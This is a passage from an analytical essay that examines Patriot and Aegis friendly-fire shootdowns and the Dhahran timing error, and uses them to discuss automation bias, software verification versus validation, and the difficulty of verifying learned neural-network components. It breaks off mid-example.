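After a Patriot battery shot down the Tornado, commanders had batteries put their launchers on standby while the computers stayed in automatic mode. The system could still track and classify missiles, but could not fire until someone returned a launcher to ready. Hawley thinks the commanders wanted a human to take a second look before each shot.

On 2 April two F/A-18s were near Karbala, in central Iraq, returning to the aircraft carrier Kitty Hawk. According to US Central Command's summary of its investigation, reported in The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004), one Patriot battery identified an F/A-18 as an Iraqi missile. It alerted the battalion's command centre, which also designated the track as a missile. Seconds later a second battery, nearer the front, reported a missile heading for it and the unit it was defending.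 Each report made the operators more confident in the others. The command centre then ordered two missiles launched, which killed the pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White.

Hawley describes the last part differently. He says the officer in charge at the command centre ordered the batteries to bring their launchers to ready, intending only to prepare for a shot. But the batteries were in automatic mode, which the officer either did not know or had forgotten, and the first available launcher fired. Central Command may have recorded the effect of the order instead of its intention. Hawley also says that electromagnetic interference between radars had produced a false missile track, and that the interceptor, searching for the nonexistent missile with its own seeker, found the F/A-18. Neither account gives the time available for the decision.

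The second battery's report should have carried less weight than it did. If each battery raised a false alarm on one track in 1,000 and their errors were independent, both would be wrong about only one track in a million. But if interference can affect both radars, or both computers apply the same poor criteria, a second alarm adds much less evidence. The crews saw two matching reports and apparently had no way to tell that the reports might share a cause.

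CBS-11 News (2004) found that a Patriot unit in Jordan had experienced similar problems with false tracks in the months before, but that the Army had not alerted other Patriot operators or the aircrews flying above them. The station's reporter, Robert Riggs, spent part of the war with a Patriot unit. In his account, retold by The Register, operators saw nonexistent ballistic missiles on their screens, as well as friendly aircraft that the system had labelled as missiles. He once saw a technician from Raytheon, Patriot's manufacturer, run into a command post shouting at the crew not to shoot.

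The Air Force, which had operational control of the batteries, then took away their authority to fire, even in self-defence. The batteries launched no more missiles during the war. A Patriot battery was at first suspected of a shootdown over Kuwait in March 2026, but press reports later attributed it to a Kuwaiti fighter.

### What the Army already knew

The Defense Science Board judged Patriot's defence against missiles in 2003 a substantial success. Batteries engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas they were defending, and none caused damage. The board warned that there was often too little data to establish the exact causes of the friendly-fire incidents, but it identified three shortfalls.

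Mode 4 IFF performed very poorly, as it had in many training exercises, and the board was puzzled that nobody had properly fixed it. Patriot, Aegis and the Air Force's radar aircraft did not share enough information, so a battery could be "very much alone". Patriot's largely automatic operation also suited a heavy missile attack better than the war its crews were fighting. In 30 days, coalition aircraft flew 41,000 sorties and Patriot engaged nine ballistic missiles, or more than 4,000 friendly flights per missile.

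An Army briefing on the lessons of the war, obtained by Government Executive, confirms that the IFF problems were already known. Earlier tests in the region had found that electronic means positively identified too few aircraft. The number of queries had overloaded some transponders. Coyle said that joint tests had exposed communications problems in identifying friendly aircraft as far back as the early 1990s. The briefing also recommended "procedural" identification, such as setting aside safe areas for friendly aircraft, and making every effort to keep batteries from operating on their own.

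Hawley reports that a series of operational tests before the war had shown that Patriot's automatic logic could misclassify tracks. Developers did not fully correct the problem in later software, and warnings about it did not reach the crews' training or procedures. The Army still fielded successive versions of the system.

Hawley calculates that two of the 11 American Patriot engagements in the war, or 18 per cent, were attacks on friendly aircraft. Those two losses amount to about one per 20,000 sorties. In the terms used earlier for the classifier, the precision of Patriot's shots was 82 per cent, even though nearly all friendly flights were unharmed. When real missiles are so much rarer than friendly aircraft, even a very low error rate per aircraft can make a large share of the shots wrong, and tests of ordinary size can easily miss an error that rare.

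### Why crews trusted the machine

In 2004 Major General Michael Vane, who commanded the Army's air defence centre, asked Hawley's laboratory to explain the shootdowns. He described the operators' job as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic", and he worried about what he called their "absolute trust in automation".

Hawley and his colleagues traced that trust to decisions made years earlier. Designers had automated one function after another and left the remaining tasks to operators without establishing whether people could do them. The operator's job gradually changed from controlling the weapon to supervising a computer. Patriot's apparent success against Scuds in 1991 then encouraged the Army to believe in the system, and its air defence units developed a culture of reacting quickly, engaging early and "trusting the system without question".

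Training reinforced the habit. The Army's board of inquiry criticised the training for emphasising "rote drills" over judgment. Crews practised standard procedures until they could perform them well. Because evaluations rewarded this, crews and their commanders took it as proof that the crews were ready for combat. The Army also tended to put inexperienced people in key positions. According to the briefing, as reported by Government Executive, 12 years of concentrating on ballistic missiles had also weakened officers' ability to keep track of aircraft.

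The result was automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. This was not unreasonable from the crews' perspective, because they had been told the system was reliable, had seldom practised with false alarms, and might die if they hesitated over a real anti-radiation missile. Hawley had warned of these problems in a 1992 paper, so he is partly assessing his own prediction. But the British inquiry and the Defense Science Board independently reached similar conclusions about how crews were trained to trust the system.

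### The Dhahran failure of 1991

An earlier Patriot failure had a very different cause. On 25 February 1991, a battery at Dhahran, Saudi Arabia, failed to track an incoming Scud, which hit an Army barracks and killed 28 Americans. GAO's *Patriot Missile Defense* (1992) attributed the failure to an error in how the computer calculated time.

Patriot's clock counted tenths of a second as whole numbers. To convert the count into seconds, the software multiplied it by 0.1. In binary, 0.1 is an endless fraction, as one third is in decimal, and the computer's 24-bit registers cut it short. Skeel, in *Roundoff Error and the Patriot Missile*, worked out that the stored value was too small by one part in 2^20, or roughly one in a million. The error therefore grew as follows:

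Error in each tenth of a second: 0.1 × 2^−20 ≈ 0.000000095 seconds

Tenths of a second in 100 hours: 100 × 3,600 × 10 = 3,600,000

Total error after 100 hours: 3,600,000 × 0.1 × 2^−20 ≈ 0.3433 seconds

This matches the figure from GAO. After detecting a possible Scud, Patriot used its speed and the time to predict where it would appear next, and then processed echoes only from that area, called the range gate. An error in time moved the gate away from the missile:

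| Hours of continuous running | Error in time (seconds) | Shift of the range gate (metres) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0034 | 7 |
| 8 | 0.0275 | 55 |
| 20 | 0.0687 | 137 |
| 100 | 0.3433 | 687 |

After about 20 hours the Scud would fall outside the gate. The battery at Dhahran had been running for more than 100. (The distances imply a Scud speed of about 2,000 metres per second. At the 3,750 miles per hour that GAO gives elsewhere in the audit, the final shift would be about 575 metres, which is still far too much.)

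The rounding error alone would have done no harm. Tracking depends on the time between two radar pulses, and if the software had converted both times in the same way, their errors would have almost cancelled out. But Skeel found that programmers adapting Patriot to fast ballistic missiles had added a more accurate conversion routine without inserting it everywhere it was needed. The software then subtracted a less accurate time from a more accurate one, which left the full accumulated error in the result and made the program worse than it was before the change.

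Israeli users recorded data from their batteries and reported a loss of accuracy after eight hours. The Army received their data on 11 February and released corrected software on 16 February. The new software reached Dhahran on 26 February, the day after the attack. In the meantime, users received a warning about "very long run times" that did not specify a length. Restarting the computer every few hours would have reset the clock, and each restart took at most 90 seconds.

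### Code that breaks its specification, and a specification that is wrong

At Dhahran the program did not do what its designers intended. They wanted an accurate time difference, and the code calculated an inaccurate one. An engineer could find the discrepancy by reading the program, predict its size with a few lines of arithmetic and repair it with a patch. GAO auditors examined the code and checked the Army's correction by repeating the key calculations. In principle, verification should catch this kind of fault. (The original design also assumed that a battery would run for only a few hours at one location, so the war had moved outside the operating envelope as well.)

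The Tornado's loss was the other kind of failure, a failure of validation. The aircraft's descent met the computer's criteria for an anti-radiation missile, so the computer labelled it as one. A tester who compared the program with those criteria would have found nothing wrong, but the criteria did not distinguish well between missiles and aircraft over Kuwait. The case fits a premise that McCarthy takes from the MIT engineer Nancy Leveson, that highly reliable software is not necessarily safe.

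The F/A-18 shootdown is harder to classify. A false track caused by interference is a fault in the radar system, but Hawley's account does not establish whether engineers had specified how the software should handle such interference. The launch itself seems to have followed the design, since a battery in automatic mode was supposed to fire once it had a target and a ready launcher. The failure at that stage was in the improvised procedure, which relied on an officer remembering what "ready" would do. The F-16 incident is too thinly documented to assign to either kind. On the public evidence, the two shootdowns were mainly failures of specification, though this is clear for the Tornado and less certain for the F/A-18.

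A wrong specification is harder to repair than wrong code, because there may be no correct version to restore. Narrower criteria would have protected the Tornado, but might also have missed a real missile with an unusual flight path. Still, because Patriot's rules were written down, investigators could identify the criteria that the Tornado had met and say that they were too broad. McCarthy notes that the crew could have typed in narrower ones if headquarters had told them to. A learned classifier could make the same mistake if its training data contained too few friendly jets with failed transponders diving towards a runway, but the crew would have no stored criterion to tighten.

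### Were training and organisation the main cause?

There is a good case that the shootdowns were largely failures of people, procedures and planning. Most of the eight contributory factors that the British board listed in the Tornado's loss fell into those categories. A data link would have given the battery that shot down the Tornado a better chance of recognising the aircraft, and with different training its crew might have waited. The officer who ordered the launchers to ready needed to know what mode they were in. The Army's board said the system was "too lethal" for crews with such limited training.

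But better training would not have repaired the Tornado's IFF, narrowed the criteria or removed a false track. It could only have given the Patriot crew a better chance of overruling the computer, with little information and perhaps only seconds to act. The British board acknowledged that a working IFF reply would have saved the Tornado even with the same Patriot crew. Training and organisation seem to be a better explanation for why nobody stopped the errors than for why they occurred.

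In 2007 Hawley recommended better-trained crews and a redesign of how they controlled the system. By 2017 he doubted that anyone could say what training would be adequate for supervising such a weapon, and he called reliable human supervision of complex automation an unreasonable expectation in many respects. The Army had by then revised its training and added more oversight of firing decisions, but similar incidents still occurred in tests of new Patriot software, especially when events did not follow the script.

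The organisational explanation does not excuse the approval process, because that process relied on the crews. Hawley found that the Army had assumed operators would compensate for known classification errors but had never tested whether they could. Testers treated soldiers' performance as a secondary support issue, separate from the weapon's performance. After the war, a major software update again produced friendly-fire incidents in its operational test, but the request to release it to units mostly ignored the problems with crews and training. Army rules required programme managers to produce a plan for correcting equipment faults before such a release. For training faults, the independent evaluator could notify the responsible commands but could not require them to respond.

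## What do the Vincennes and Gettysburg shootdowns show about Aegis and its crews?

In July 1988 the US cruiser Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner, and in December 2024 the cruiser Gettysburg shot down an American fighter. Both ships carried Aegis, and in both cases the captain decided to fire. In 2003, by contrast, a Patriot battery apparently launched at an F/A-18 when an officer only meant to get the launchers ready. The Aegis cases therefore show how well a human safeguard works when people make the final decision.

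### What Aegis automates

Aegis connects a powerful radar, the SPY-1, to computers that track many ships and aircraft at once. The computers give each object a track number, record its course, speed and height, and share the track with other ships over a data link. They also send identification friend or foe (IFF) queries. But in 1988 Aegis did not recognise types of aircraft. Admiral William Crowe, then chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, stressed that this remained a matter for human judgment in his endorsement of Rear Admiral William Fogarty's report on the airliner's loss, the U.S. Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988).

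Crews can automate further steps by setting rules in advance, which the Navy calls doctrine. On the day of the shootdown, one rule on the Vincennes sent IFF queries once a minute to tracks more than five nautical miles away. Another would label an unidentified track as an assumed enemy if it was at least 30 nautical miles away, above 55,000 feet and flying at 1,150 to 2,200 knots. Crews can also set rules that let Aegis fire by itself at tracks that meet certain conditions.

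Anyone who reads these rules can predict what they will do, as with the three-condition missile classifier described earlier. A person labeled the airliner an assumed enemy. It was climbing through 12,000 feet at 380 knots and could not have met the rules' conditions for that label.

### Iran Air Flight 655

On the morning of 3 July 1988, during the Iran–Iraq War, the Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats near the Strait of Hormuz. Flight 655, an Airbus carrying 290 people, took off for Dubai from Bandar Abbas, an airport that civilian and military aircraft shared. The ship's radar picked it up at 47 miles. An operator labelled it "unknown, assumed enemy", as standing orders in the Gulf required for every track from Iran. Seven minutes later Captain Will Rogers turned the firing key.

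About three minutes after the radar detected the aircraft, the sailor in charge of identification announced that it was an F-14 fighter. He had seen an IFF reply in Mode II, a military mode, with the code 1100, which the ship's intelligence linked to Iranian F-14s. The Airbus was replying only in Mode III, which civilian and military aircraft both use, with the code 6760.

Fogarty traced the error to how the IFF equipment worked. When the operator selected a track, his set checked for replies from the aircraft's position at that moment and did not follow the aircraft as it moved. He left it there for almost 90 seconds. At roughly 300 knots, the airliner would have flown about 7.5 miles in that time, while the set still covered the area around the airfield. Atmospheric conditions that morning could carry signals unusually far, so the reply may well have come from a military aircraft on the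 ground. The main Aegis computers, which stored IFF replies only when they could match them to a track, never recorded a Mode II reply from Flight 655.

A sailor then used the identification to label the track "F-14" on one of the large screens. The crew had a timetable of commercial flights, but Flight 655 was 27 minutes late. The crew radioed repeated warnings and got no answer, probably because the pilots were talking to air traffic control and not listening to the distress frequency. One officer jumped up and said "possible COMAIR", meaning a commercial aircraft, and Rogers raised a hand to acknowledge him. Rogers had permission to fire at 20 miles but held off, because the ship had detected none of the electronic signals he would have expected from an attacking fighter.

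When the airliner was about 15 miles away, the petty officer who relayed information about air tracks began reporting that it was descending. The ship's data tapes show that it climbed continuously until the missiles hit it.

| | What Aegis recorded around the time of firing | What the ship reported afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Height | 12,400 to 13,000 feet, climbing | 7,800 feet, descending |
| Speed | 380 to 385 knots | 445 knots |
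| Course | 211 degrees | 185 degrees |
| IFF | Mode III, code 6760 | Mode II, code 1100, and Mode III, code 6675 |

Rogers turned the key 20 to 30 seconds after the first report of a descent. The missiles hit the airliner at 13,500 feet, eight miles from the ship, and killed everyone aboard. One supervisor recalled reading a height of 7,800 feet as the missiles struck, but Fogarty concluded that he had seen this height 33 seconds later, as the aircraft fell. The crew's version also reached the public. The Los Angeles Times' *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate* reported that Crowe had first announced that the aircraft was diving and had left its air corridor, and that Fogarty found neither was true.

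The American frigate Sides, which did not have Aegis, was also following the aircraft from about 18 miles away. The ship's operators saw the aircraft climbing, and some thought it was a civilian flight. Their captain decided it was no threat. His decision was easier because the aircraft was not flying towards his ship, but his crew was under the same general alert and still read the height correctly in time.

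### Why the crew misread correct data

The captain of the Vincennes and his senior officers followed the battle on four large screens, each 42 inches square. The screens could show a track's course, speed and label, but not its height. An officer had to read the height from a small numerical display on a console, and compare successive readings to tell whether the aircraft was climbing. The large screens therefore showed the label a sailor had mistakenly given the aircraft, but not the height the computer had correctly measured. Fogarty considered height one of the most useful signs that an aircraft had no hostile intent.

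He recommended giving crews the option of showing altitude on the large screens and looking for a way to make the IFF set follow the selected track. Crowe wanted the screens to show whether an aircraft was climbing or descending, and asked for more work on how Aegis presented urgent information.

But a better screen might not have been enough. Rogers's adviser on air defence had the correct height on the console in front of him and did not check it. He testified that "data to me doesn't mean anything, because I reacted to people" whom he knew to be reliable. He was also reporting by radio on both the air and surface battles, which left him less time to assess the aircraft for himself.

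The crew was under great strain. One of the ship's guns had jammed, and a hard turn at 30 knots to keep the other pointed at the gunboats threw books and equipment to the floor of the control room. A missile operator pressed the same button more than 20 times without effect because the officer coordinating air defence had not finished authorising the launch. That officer, who was inexperienced in the post, kept pressing the wrong buttons until three seconds after Rogers had turned the key.

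A Navy psychiatrist and a physiologist thought the petty officer might have unconsciously distorted what he saw to fit his belief that an F-14 was attacking. They called this "scenario fulfillment". Fogarty also considered a simpler explanation, that the petty officer may have called out distances that others heard as heights, or swapped the two numbers himself. The aircraft was 11 miles away when it was at about 12,000 feet, so a count of "eleven, ten, nine" miles would have sounded like a descent. The investigators could not determine which explanation was right.

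The senior officers disagreed about how much these errors mattered. Crowe thought Rogers would probably have fired anyway, because an unidentified aircraft was approaching from a military airfield and ignoring warnings. General George Crist, who headed Central Command, thought the report of a rapid descent might have been pivotal. Fogarty wrote that Rogers might not have fired if he had relied only on the Aegis data. Crist and Fogarty have the better case, because Rogers had already held his fire once, at 20 miles, when a piece of evidence for an attack was missing. He might have done so again if he had known the aircraft was climbing.

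### Did Aegis work?

Fogarty and Crowe both concluded that Aegis had performed as designed. Time's *Blaming Men Not Machines* reported that Navy leaders had feared Aegis would be found at fault, until leaks from the investigation blamed the crew. The Los Angeles Times' *Pentagon Admits Error in Downing Iranian Jet, Clears Captain, Crew* reported that in the end the Pentagon accepted that downing the jet was a mistake but cleared Rogers.

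*Machine Failing* (2024), an article in the Texas National Security Review, argues that verdicts like this one define software failure too narrowly, because they count only departures from the specification. It traces the problem to how the military buys software. Contractors settle the requirements early and write the program, and operators mostly try it near the end, when changes are expensive. The article cites a study of military aviation mishaps in which 70 to 90 per cent of safety-relevant decisions were made at the concept stage.

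The argument fits the Vincennes fairly well. The large screens did not show altitude, and the IFF set did not follow a moving track. Both were design decisions, not coding errors, so a check against the specification would have passed them. They were failures of validation, like the overly broad missile criteria that contributed to the loss of the Tornado in 2003.

Aegis was also operating outside the conditions it was mainly designed for. According to the U.S. Department of Defense, the Navy's tools for telling friendly from hostile aircraft were designed primarily for the open ocean. More than 1,000 commercial flights a week crossed the Persian Gulf, and the Vincennes was less than 50 miles from an airport. Fogarty suggested that future exercises include drones that fly like airliners near simulated enemies. A crew that had practised only against attackers would have had little experience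 of deciding not to fire.

### The Gettysburg, 22 December 2024

The Gettysburg was escorting the aircraft carrier Harry S. Truman in the Red Sea and commanding the air defence of the carrier's group. American aircraft had just attacked the Houthis, an armed movement in Yemen, who responded with drones and anti-ship cruise missiles sooner than the Navy expected. TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* gives the most detailed public account of what followed. It draws on an investigation that the Navy published in December 2025 with many passages censored.

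As the carrier's aircraft returned that night, the Gettysburg's crew mistook an F/A-18 for a Houthi cruise missile. The jet was serving as a tanker and was about to land. Its pilot and weapons officer saw the ship's missile turn towards them and ejected before it hit. The cruiser then fired at another F/A-18 about a minute behind. That pilot accelerated, and the missile passed one or two aircraft lengths behind him. According to Air Force Times, the ship had also targeted a third F/A-18 but did not fire at it.

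Much of the equipment that should have identified the jets was unreliable. Link 16, a network through which ships and aircraft share their positions and identities, had been failing for weeks and was down for about three hours that evening. The IFF system also failed intermittently, sometimes showing old replies and sometimes omitting replies in Mode 5, a newer encrypted code. It was not working at the time of the shootdown, and the people on watch did not know. The ship had reduced its radar coverage so a helicopter could land, and restored it only shortly before firing. A radar plane overhead was also having trouble with its radar.

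The Gettysburg's crew also had a poor idea of which aircraft were still flying. Air Force Times reports that observers on the ship believed all friendly aircraft had landed, and they had labelled the two F/A-18s "unknown". The ship had spent only seven of the previous 45 days with the carrier group and had not helped plan that day's strikes. During the evening, commanders had reassigned some of the attacking jets to air defence, which surprised the captain, Justin Hodges, so much that he called his superiors about it.

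The group was then slow to stop the firing. Someone called "Stop shooting at us" over a voice circuit, but the officer responsible for ordering a halt did not do so until almost five minutes after the first report of an engagement. The Gettysburg had launched both missiles within about a minute.

### Crew error and faulty equipment

Breaking Defense's *Navy blames crew, training for losing F-18s, other mishaps* quotes the investigators' finding that the captain's decision was "neither reasonable nor prudent". (TWZ's quotation has "responsible" instead of "reasonable".) Investigators also faulted people throughout the chain of command for relying too much on the accuracy of the ship's technology. The Navy removed Hodges from command in January 2025. Vice Admiral George Wikoff, who commanded the fleet, accepted that he too had failed to assess how much risk had built up in the carrier group.

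In its public summary, *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (U.S. Fleet Forces Command, 2025), the Navy attributes the shootdown to too little joint training, a lack of "forceful backup" (crew members challenging a decision that looks wrong) on the cruiser, and a lack of cohesion in the group. The summary does not mention IFF, Link 16 or software. Yet at a briefing the same day, a Navy officer told reporters that the software problem affecting the Gettysburg's IFF existed "across the board". Another said the Navy had spent more than $55 million since the shootdown correcting faults in Aegis.

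There is still a reasonable case against the captain. The investigators concluded that he was in a position to understand and reduce both the equipment problems and the weaknesses of his crew. The IFF system had failed repeatedly on this deployment, and a crew that knows this should give much less weight to an aircraft's failure to reply.

Suppose, to use invented figures, that a working IFF system gets a reply from 99 per cent of friendly aircraft and never gets one from a missile. Silence is then 100 times as likely from a missile as from a friendly aircraft. Now suppose there is a one-in-five chance that the system is down:

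Chance that a friendly aircraft appears silent: 0.2 + (0.8 × 0.01) = 0.208

Silence is now only about five times as likely from a missile. If the crew knows that the system is down, silence is not evidence either way.

But the watch crew could not make this adjustment properly, because the ship's fault reporting had broken down and they believed the IFF was working. It is fair to accuse the command as a whole of overreliance, but rather harsh to accuse an operator who had not heard about the failure. It is also unclear from public accounts whether the displays gave any sign that something was wrong.

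The fleet-wide fault weakens the idea that one badly prepared crew was to blame, because any other Aegis ship with the same software could have seen a friendly jet that appeared not to answer. But more than 30 American warships took part in the fighting, and the Gettysburg's crew seems to have been the only one to shoot down a friendly aircraft. The best explanation is probably that the faults created a danger across the fleet, and that poor preparation and communication made this crew less likely to notice it. The Navy's summary should therefore have included the equipment faults.

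Old equipment is unlikely to explain the Gettysburg shootdown. TWZ's *F/A-18F Shot Down By Friendly Cruiser* describes the Gettysburg as the first cruiser of her class to complete a major modernisation, which included her air defence systems. Station HYPO's blog post *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears a Crown*, a less reliable source, alleges that one operator identified the jet from its radar signals, but sent his report by pressing a button, and the report got stuck in the computer. If so, the Gettysburg had the opposite problem to the Vincennes, where a wrong report reached everyone by voice while the right data stayed on the consoles.

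The Navy cleared Rogers, whose Aegis system had the right data, and blamed Hodges, whose equipment was failing. Their circumstances explain some of the difference. Rogers was in a gunfight and had less than five minutes to deal with an aircraft from an Iranian airfield, while Hodges was defending a carrier whose own jets were returning. Still, the comparison suggests that findings of blame are a poor guide to how well the technology worked.

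### Patriot crews and Aegis crews

A month before the Gettysburg shootdown, Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita (2024) of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology published *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, which compares how the Army used Patriot and the Navy used Aegis. They summarise the Army's approach as "a bias towards the system" and the Navy's as "a bias towards the human". The two services had similar technology, but their training, procedures and doctrine encouraged different habits. On this view, Patriot crews trusted the machine too much, while Aegis is an example of harm from a bias against automation.

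The Vincennes fits this description only partly. At the end, Rogers's adviser did trust his colleagues' word over the numbers on his console. But the chain of errors began with ordinary automation bias, when a sailor accepted a reading from the IFF set without checking that it came from the right aircraft.

The Gettysburg shootdown resembles the Patriot case more closely. Like the battery that shot down the Tornado, the ship had a poor data link, no IFF reply from the aircraft, and a track that the crew took for an incoming missile. The investigators criticised reliance on technology, much as the Army's critics had after 2003. The Navy's reputation for tighter human control is accurate about who decides to fire. On the Vincennes, for example, only the captain and the tactical action officer had authority to release weapons. But the person deciding doesn't necessarily have better information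 than the machine.

Kahn and colleagues warned that accidents remain possible even where an organisation tries to counter automation bias, especially when people are under stress. Nobody can use these incidents to show that one service is safer than another, because that would require knowing how many friendly and civilian aircraft had flown safely within range of each system under comparable conditions.

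*Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk* (Scharre, 2016) explains that the damage also depends on how quickly someone can stop a weapon after it begins to fail. Paul Scharre, then at the think tank CNAS, argued that a person who must approve each engagement acts as a natural fail-safe. Without that person, a faulty weapon could keep attacking the wrong targets until it ran out of ammunition. If many weapons shared the fault, they could all fail together.

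This is a good argument for keeping a person in the decision, and the fault across the Aegis fleet strengthens it. If every ship had been set to fire automatically at unidentified tracks that looked like missiles, the same IFF problem could have led to many more shootdowns. But a human fail-safe works only if the person can recognise the failure. Scharre argues that effective control requires operators to be able to predict when a system will go wrong as well as step in when it does. Hodges could have refused to fire at either jet, but he and his crew didn't know they were looking at a faulty picture.

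### Trust in opposite directions

Aegis had the correct altitude for Flight 655, but the Vincennes crew believed a wrong one. The Gettysburg crew trusted a picture that was incomplete because equipment was failing. More trust in the computer might have saved the airliner, but more doubt was needed to save the F/A-18, so training crews simply to trust Aegis more or less would correct one error and make the other more likely. The Vincennes crew needed the correct altitude displayed where the captain could see it, and the Gettysburg crew needed a clear warning that their IFF system was down.

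Neither ship's targeting appears to have relied on a learned component. The rules on the Vincennes were thresholds that engineers and sailors could read, and the faults the Navy has disclosed on the Gettysburg involve IFF, data links and conventional software. Investigators could therefore compare the Vincennes crew's testimony with the recorded data, and contractors could look for the IFF fault in code that people had written. The operators had much less time, and readable software did not help them see that anything was wrong.

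## Can a learned component be verified against a written specification?

Verification depends on the first of the five assumptions, that engineers can write down correct behaviour and compare the software with it. Whether they can do this for a learned component depends mostly on its input. If a small network takes speed, height and angle as input, engineers can check it against written properties, sometimes by mathematical proof. For a network that recognises vehicles in pictures, nobody knows how to write down most of the properties that matter.

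### Checking a rule line by line

Take the invented missile rule from earlier and add a condition, that a track which gives a friendly IFF reply is never a missile. The program is then a single statement:

*If speed > 1,000 m/s, and height > 10 km, and descent angle > 40°, and there is no friendly IFF reply, label the track "missile". Otherwise label it "other".*

A reviewer first links each requirement to the part of the code that carries it out, then works backwards from the code to the requirements. If a programmer had left in a line from a training mode that labels every track "missile", that line would match no requirement, and the reviewer would ask what it was for.

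Testers then measure how much of the program their tests exercise. This rule has two branches, one for each label, so two tracks are enough to run both. But suppose the programmer typed "or" instead of "and" between the first two conditions. The program would still label a track that meets all four conditions a missile and a track that meets none "other". It would pass both tests with full branch coverage, even though it would now also label a slow aircraft in a steep dive at 11 kilometres a missile if the aircraft's transponder had failed.

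Civil aviation therefore requires a stricter measure for its most critical software, called modified condition/decision coverage. The tests must show that each condition can change the result by itself. Five tests do this for the missile rule:

| Speed (m/s) | Height (km) | Descent angle | Friendly IFF reply | Correct label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,200 | 15 | 50° | No | Missile |
| 900 | 15 | 50° | No | Other |
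| 1,200 | 9 | 50° | No | Other |
| 1,200 | 15 | 35° | No | Other |
| 1,200 | 15 | 50° | Yes | Other |

The second test exposes the mistaken "or". The five tests show that the program applies the four conditions as written, but not that 1,000 metres per second is a sensible threshold. If a track later gets a surprising label, an engineer can look up its four measurements and see why.

### Where the checks fail for a neural network

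Suppose the component is a network trained to pick out tanks in drone video. Some of its requirements are still easy to write, for example that it must find 95 per cent of tanks within three kilometres in daylight. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) keeps such requirements for the system as a whole in its guidance on machine learning. Requirements are harder to write one level down, where an engineer would normally state how the software should tell a tank from anything else.

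"A tracked armoured vehicle with a gun in a turret" is a good definition of a tank for a person who can already recognise tracks and turrets. A program receives pixels, and the pixels of a tank change with distance, angle, mud and camouflage netting. The definition must also cover self-propelled guns and burnt-out wrecks. "Hostile aircraft" is harder to define, because hostility depends on who is flying and what they intend, and opposing air forces can fly the same type of aircraft.

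SAE International and EUROCAE, the standards bodies writing civil aviation's standard for machine learning, describe why tracing fails for learned components in their presentation *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025). People design conventional software for other people to read, and they can trace its source code to functional requirements. In a learned component, the machine develops the low-level design, and nobody can trace that design directly to the component's intended function.

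Code coverage can still be measured for a neural network, but it doesn't test what the network has learned. The program that runs a typical network is a short loop that multiplies, adds, replaces negative results with zero and moves to the next layer. Processing a single picture runs nearly all of it. MIL-STD-882E calls for analysis of the code in software that can fire by itself, but an analyst could examine this loop thoroughly without learning anything about how the network recognises tanks, because that depends on the weights.

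Researchers have proposed counting neurons instead of lines of code. A neuron here is one of the small sums inside the network, and neuron coverage is the share of them that at least one test activates. A network with two neurons is enough to show the weakness of this measure. With speed *s* in kilometres per second, let

*h*₁ = max(0, *s* − 0.5)

*h*₂ = max(0, 1.5 − *s*)

Network A labels a track a missile if *h*₁ > *h*₂, which means a speed above 1,000 metres per second. Network B does so if *h*₁ > 3*h*₂, which means a speed above 1,250. Two test tracks, at 300 and 2,000 metres per second, activate both neurons in each network, giving 100 per cent neuron coverage. Both networks label both tracks correctly, yet network B misses every missile between 1,000 and 1,250 metres per second. A tester who had the written threshold would catch this error by entering 1,001, but there is no such threshold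 for identifying tanks.

An odd result is also harder to explain. An engineer can print every multiplication that led to the label "tank" and find each one arithmetically correct, but still not know why the network chose that label. Some tools highlight the pixels that most influenced a result, which can reveal that a network responded to the background instead of the vehicle. But if the tool highlights the turret, the network won't necessarily respond to the next turret in the same way. EASA wants any safety-related AI system to be explainable, but its guidance includes separate measures for the risk that remains when developers cannot fully open what it calls the "AI black box".

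### Training data as a hidden specification

The training examples replace a written definition. If annotators have labelled 6,000 pictures "tank", those pictures and the annotators' unrecorded judgments define the word for this network. In a paper for a conference of aviation authorities, EASA (2026) says that a model's behaviour cannot be separated from the data and learning process behind it.

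Errors can enter this specification unintentionally. Suppose a contractor tells its annotators to mark every tracked armoured vehicle as a tank, and a few of the vehicles are ambulances. Because the ambulances are consistently mislabelled, the network learns to call them tanks. Scattered mistakes by individual annotators would matter less, because most similar pictures would be labelled correctly and training would tend to average the mistakes out. If the same contractor labelled the test pictures, each ambulance that the network calls a tank raises the network's test score, so comparing the network with its data cannot reveal the error.

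Accidental cues are harder to spot, since every label may be correct. Suppose 95 per cent of the tanks in the developers' pictures were throwing up dust, but only 5 per cent of the other vehicles were. A network that detected only dust would be right about 95 per cent of the held-out pictures from the same collection. It would miss most parked tanks, and it might flag friendly lorries on a dirt road. Developers would probably not notice until distribution shift, a difference between the collected data and the conditions of use, made dust a poor indicator of tanks.

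Even the formula for the training penalty contains a requirement, because it sets how heavily each kind of error counts. In the version given earlier, a missile that scores 0.1 and an airliner that scores 0.9 each add 2.3 to the total. Unless a developer changes the weighting, missing a missile and labelling an airliner as a missile therefore count equally in training. Few commanders would approve that requirement if it were written down. Someone can shift the balance afterwards through the choice of threshold, but only if they realise that there is a choice to make.

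EASA's guidance asks developers to write a specification for the data, with requirements for where the data come from, how people annotate them, how complete and representative they are, and how independent the test set is from the training set. Developers must also define an operational design domain, the list of conditions in which the learned part has to work. For a camera, the list can include brightness, contrast and blur from vibration.

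This would help with the ambulances, because an auditor could read the annotators' instructions. It would help less with the dust, because an auditor can judge completeness only against the listed conditions, and dust will be listed only if somebody already suspected that it mattered.

### What solvers can prove

Engineers can also try to prove something about a network directly. The usual target is local robustness. Start with an input *x*, such as a photograph, and a small distance ε. The network is locally robust at *x* if

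for every *x′* with |*x′ᵢ* − *xᵢ*| ≤ ε for all *i*, label(*x′*) = label(*x*)

Here *xᵢ* is the brightness of one pixel in one colour. If brightness runs from 0 to 1 in 255 steps and ε is 1/255, every pixel may become one step lighter or darker, in any combination. Even a small picture allows far too many combinations to test one by one. A solver covers all of them at once by calculating limits on each neuron's output.

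The two neurons above illustrate the method. Let the output now be *h*₁ + *h*₂, and suppose the label stays the same as long as the output is above 0.7. The input is *s* = 1 and ε is 0.2, so *s* can vary between 0.8 and 1.2.

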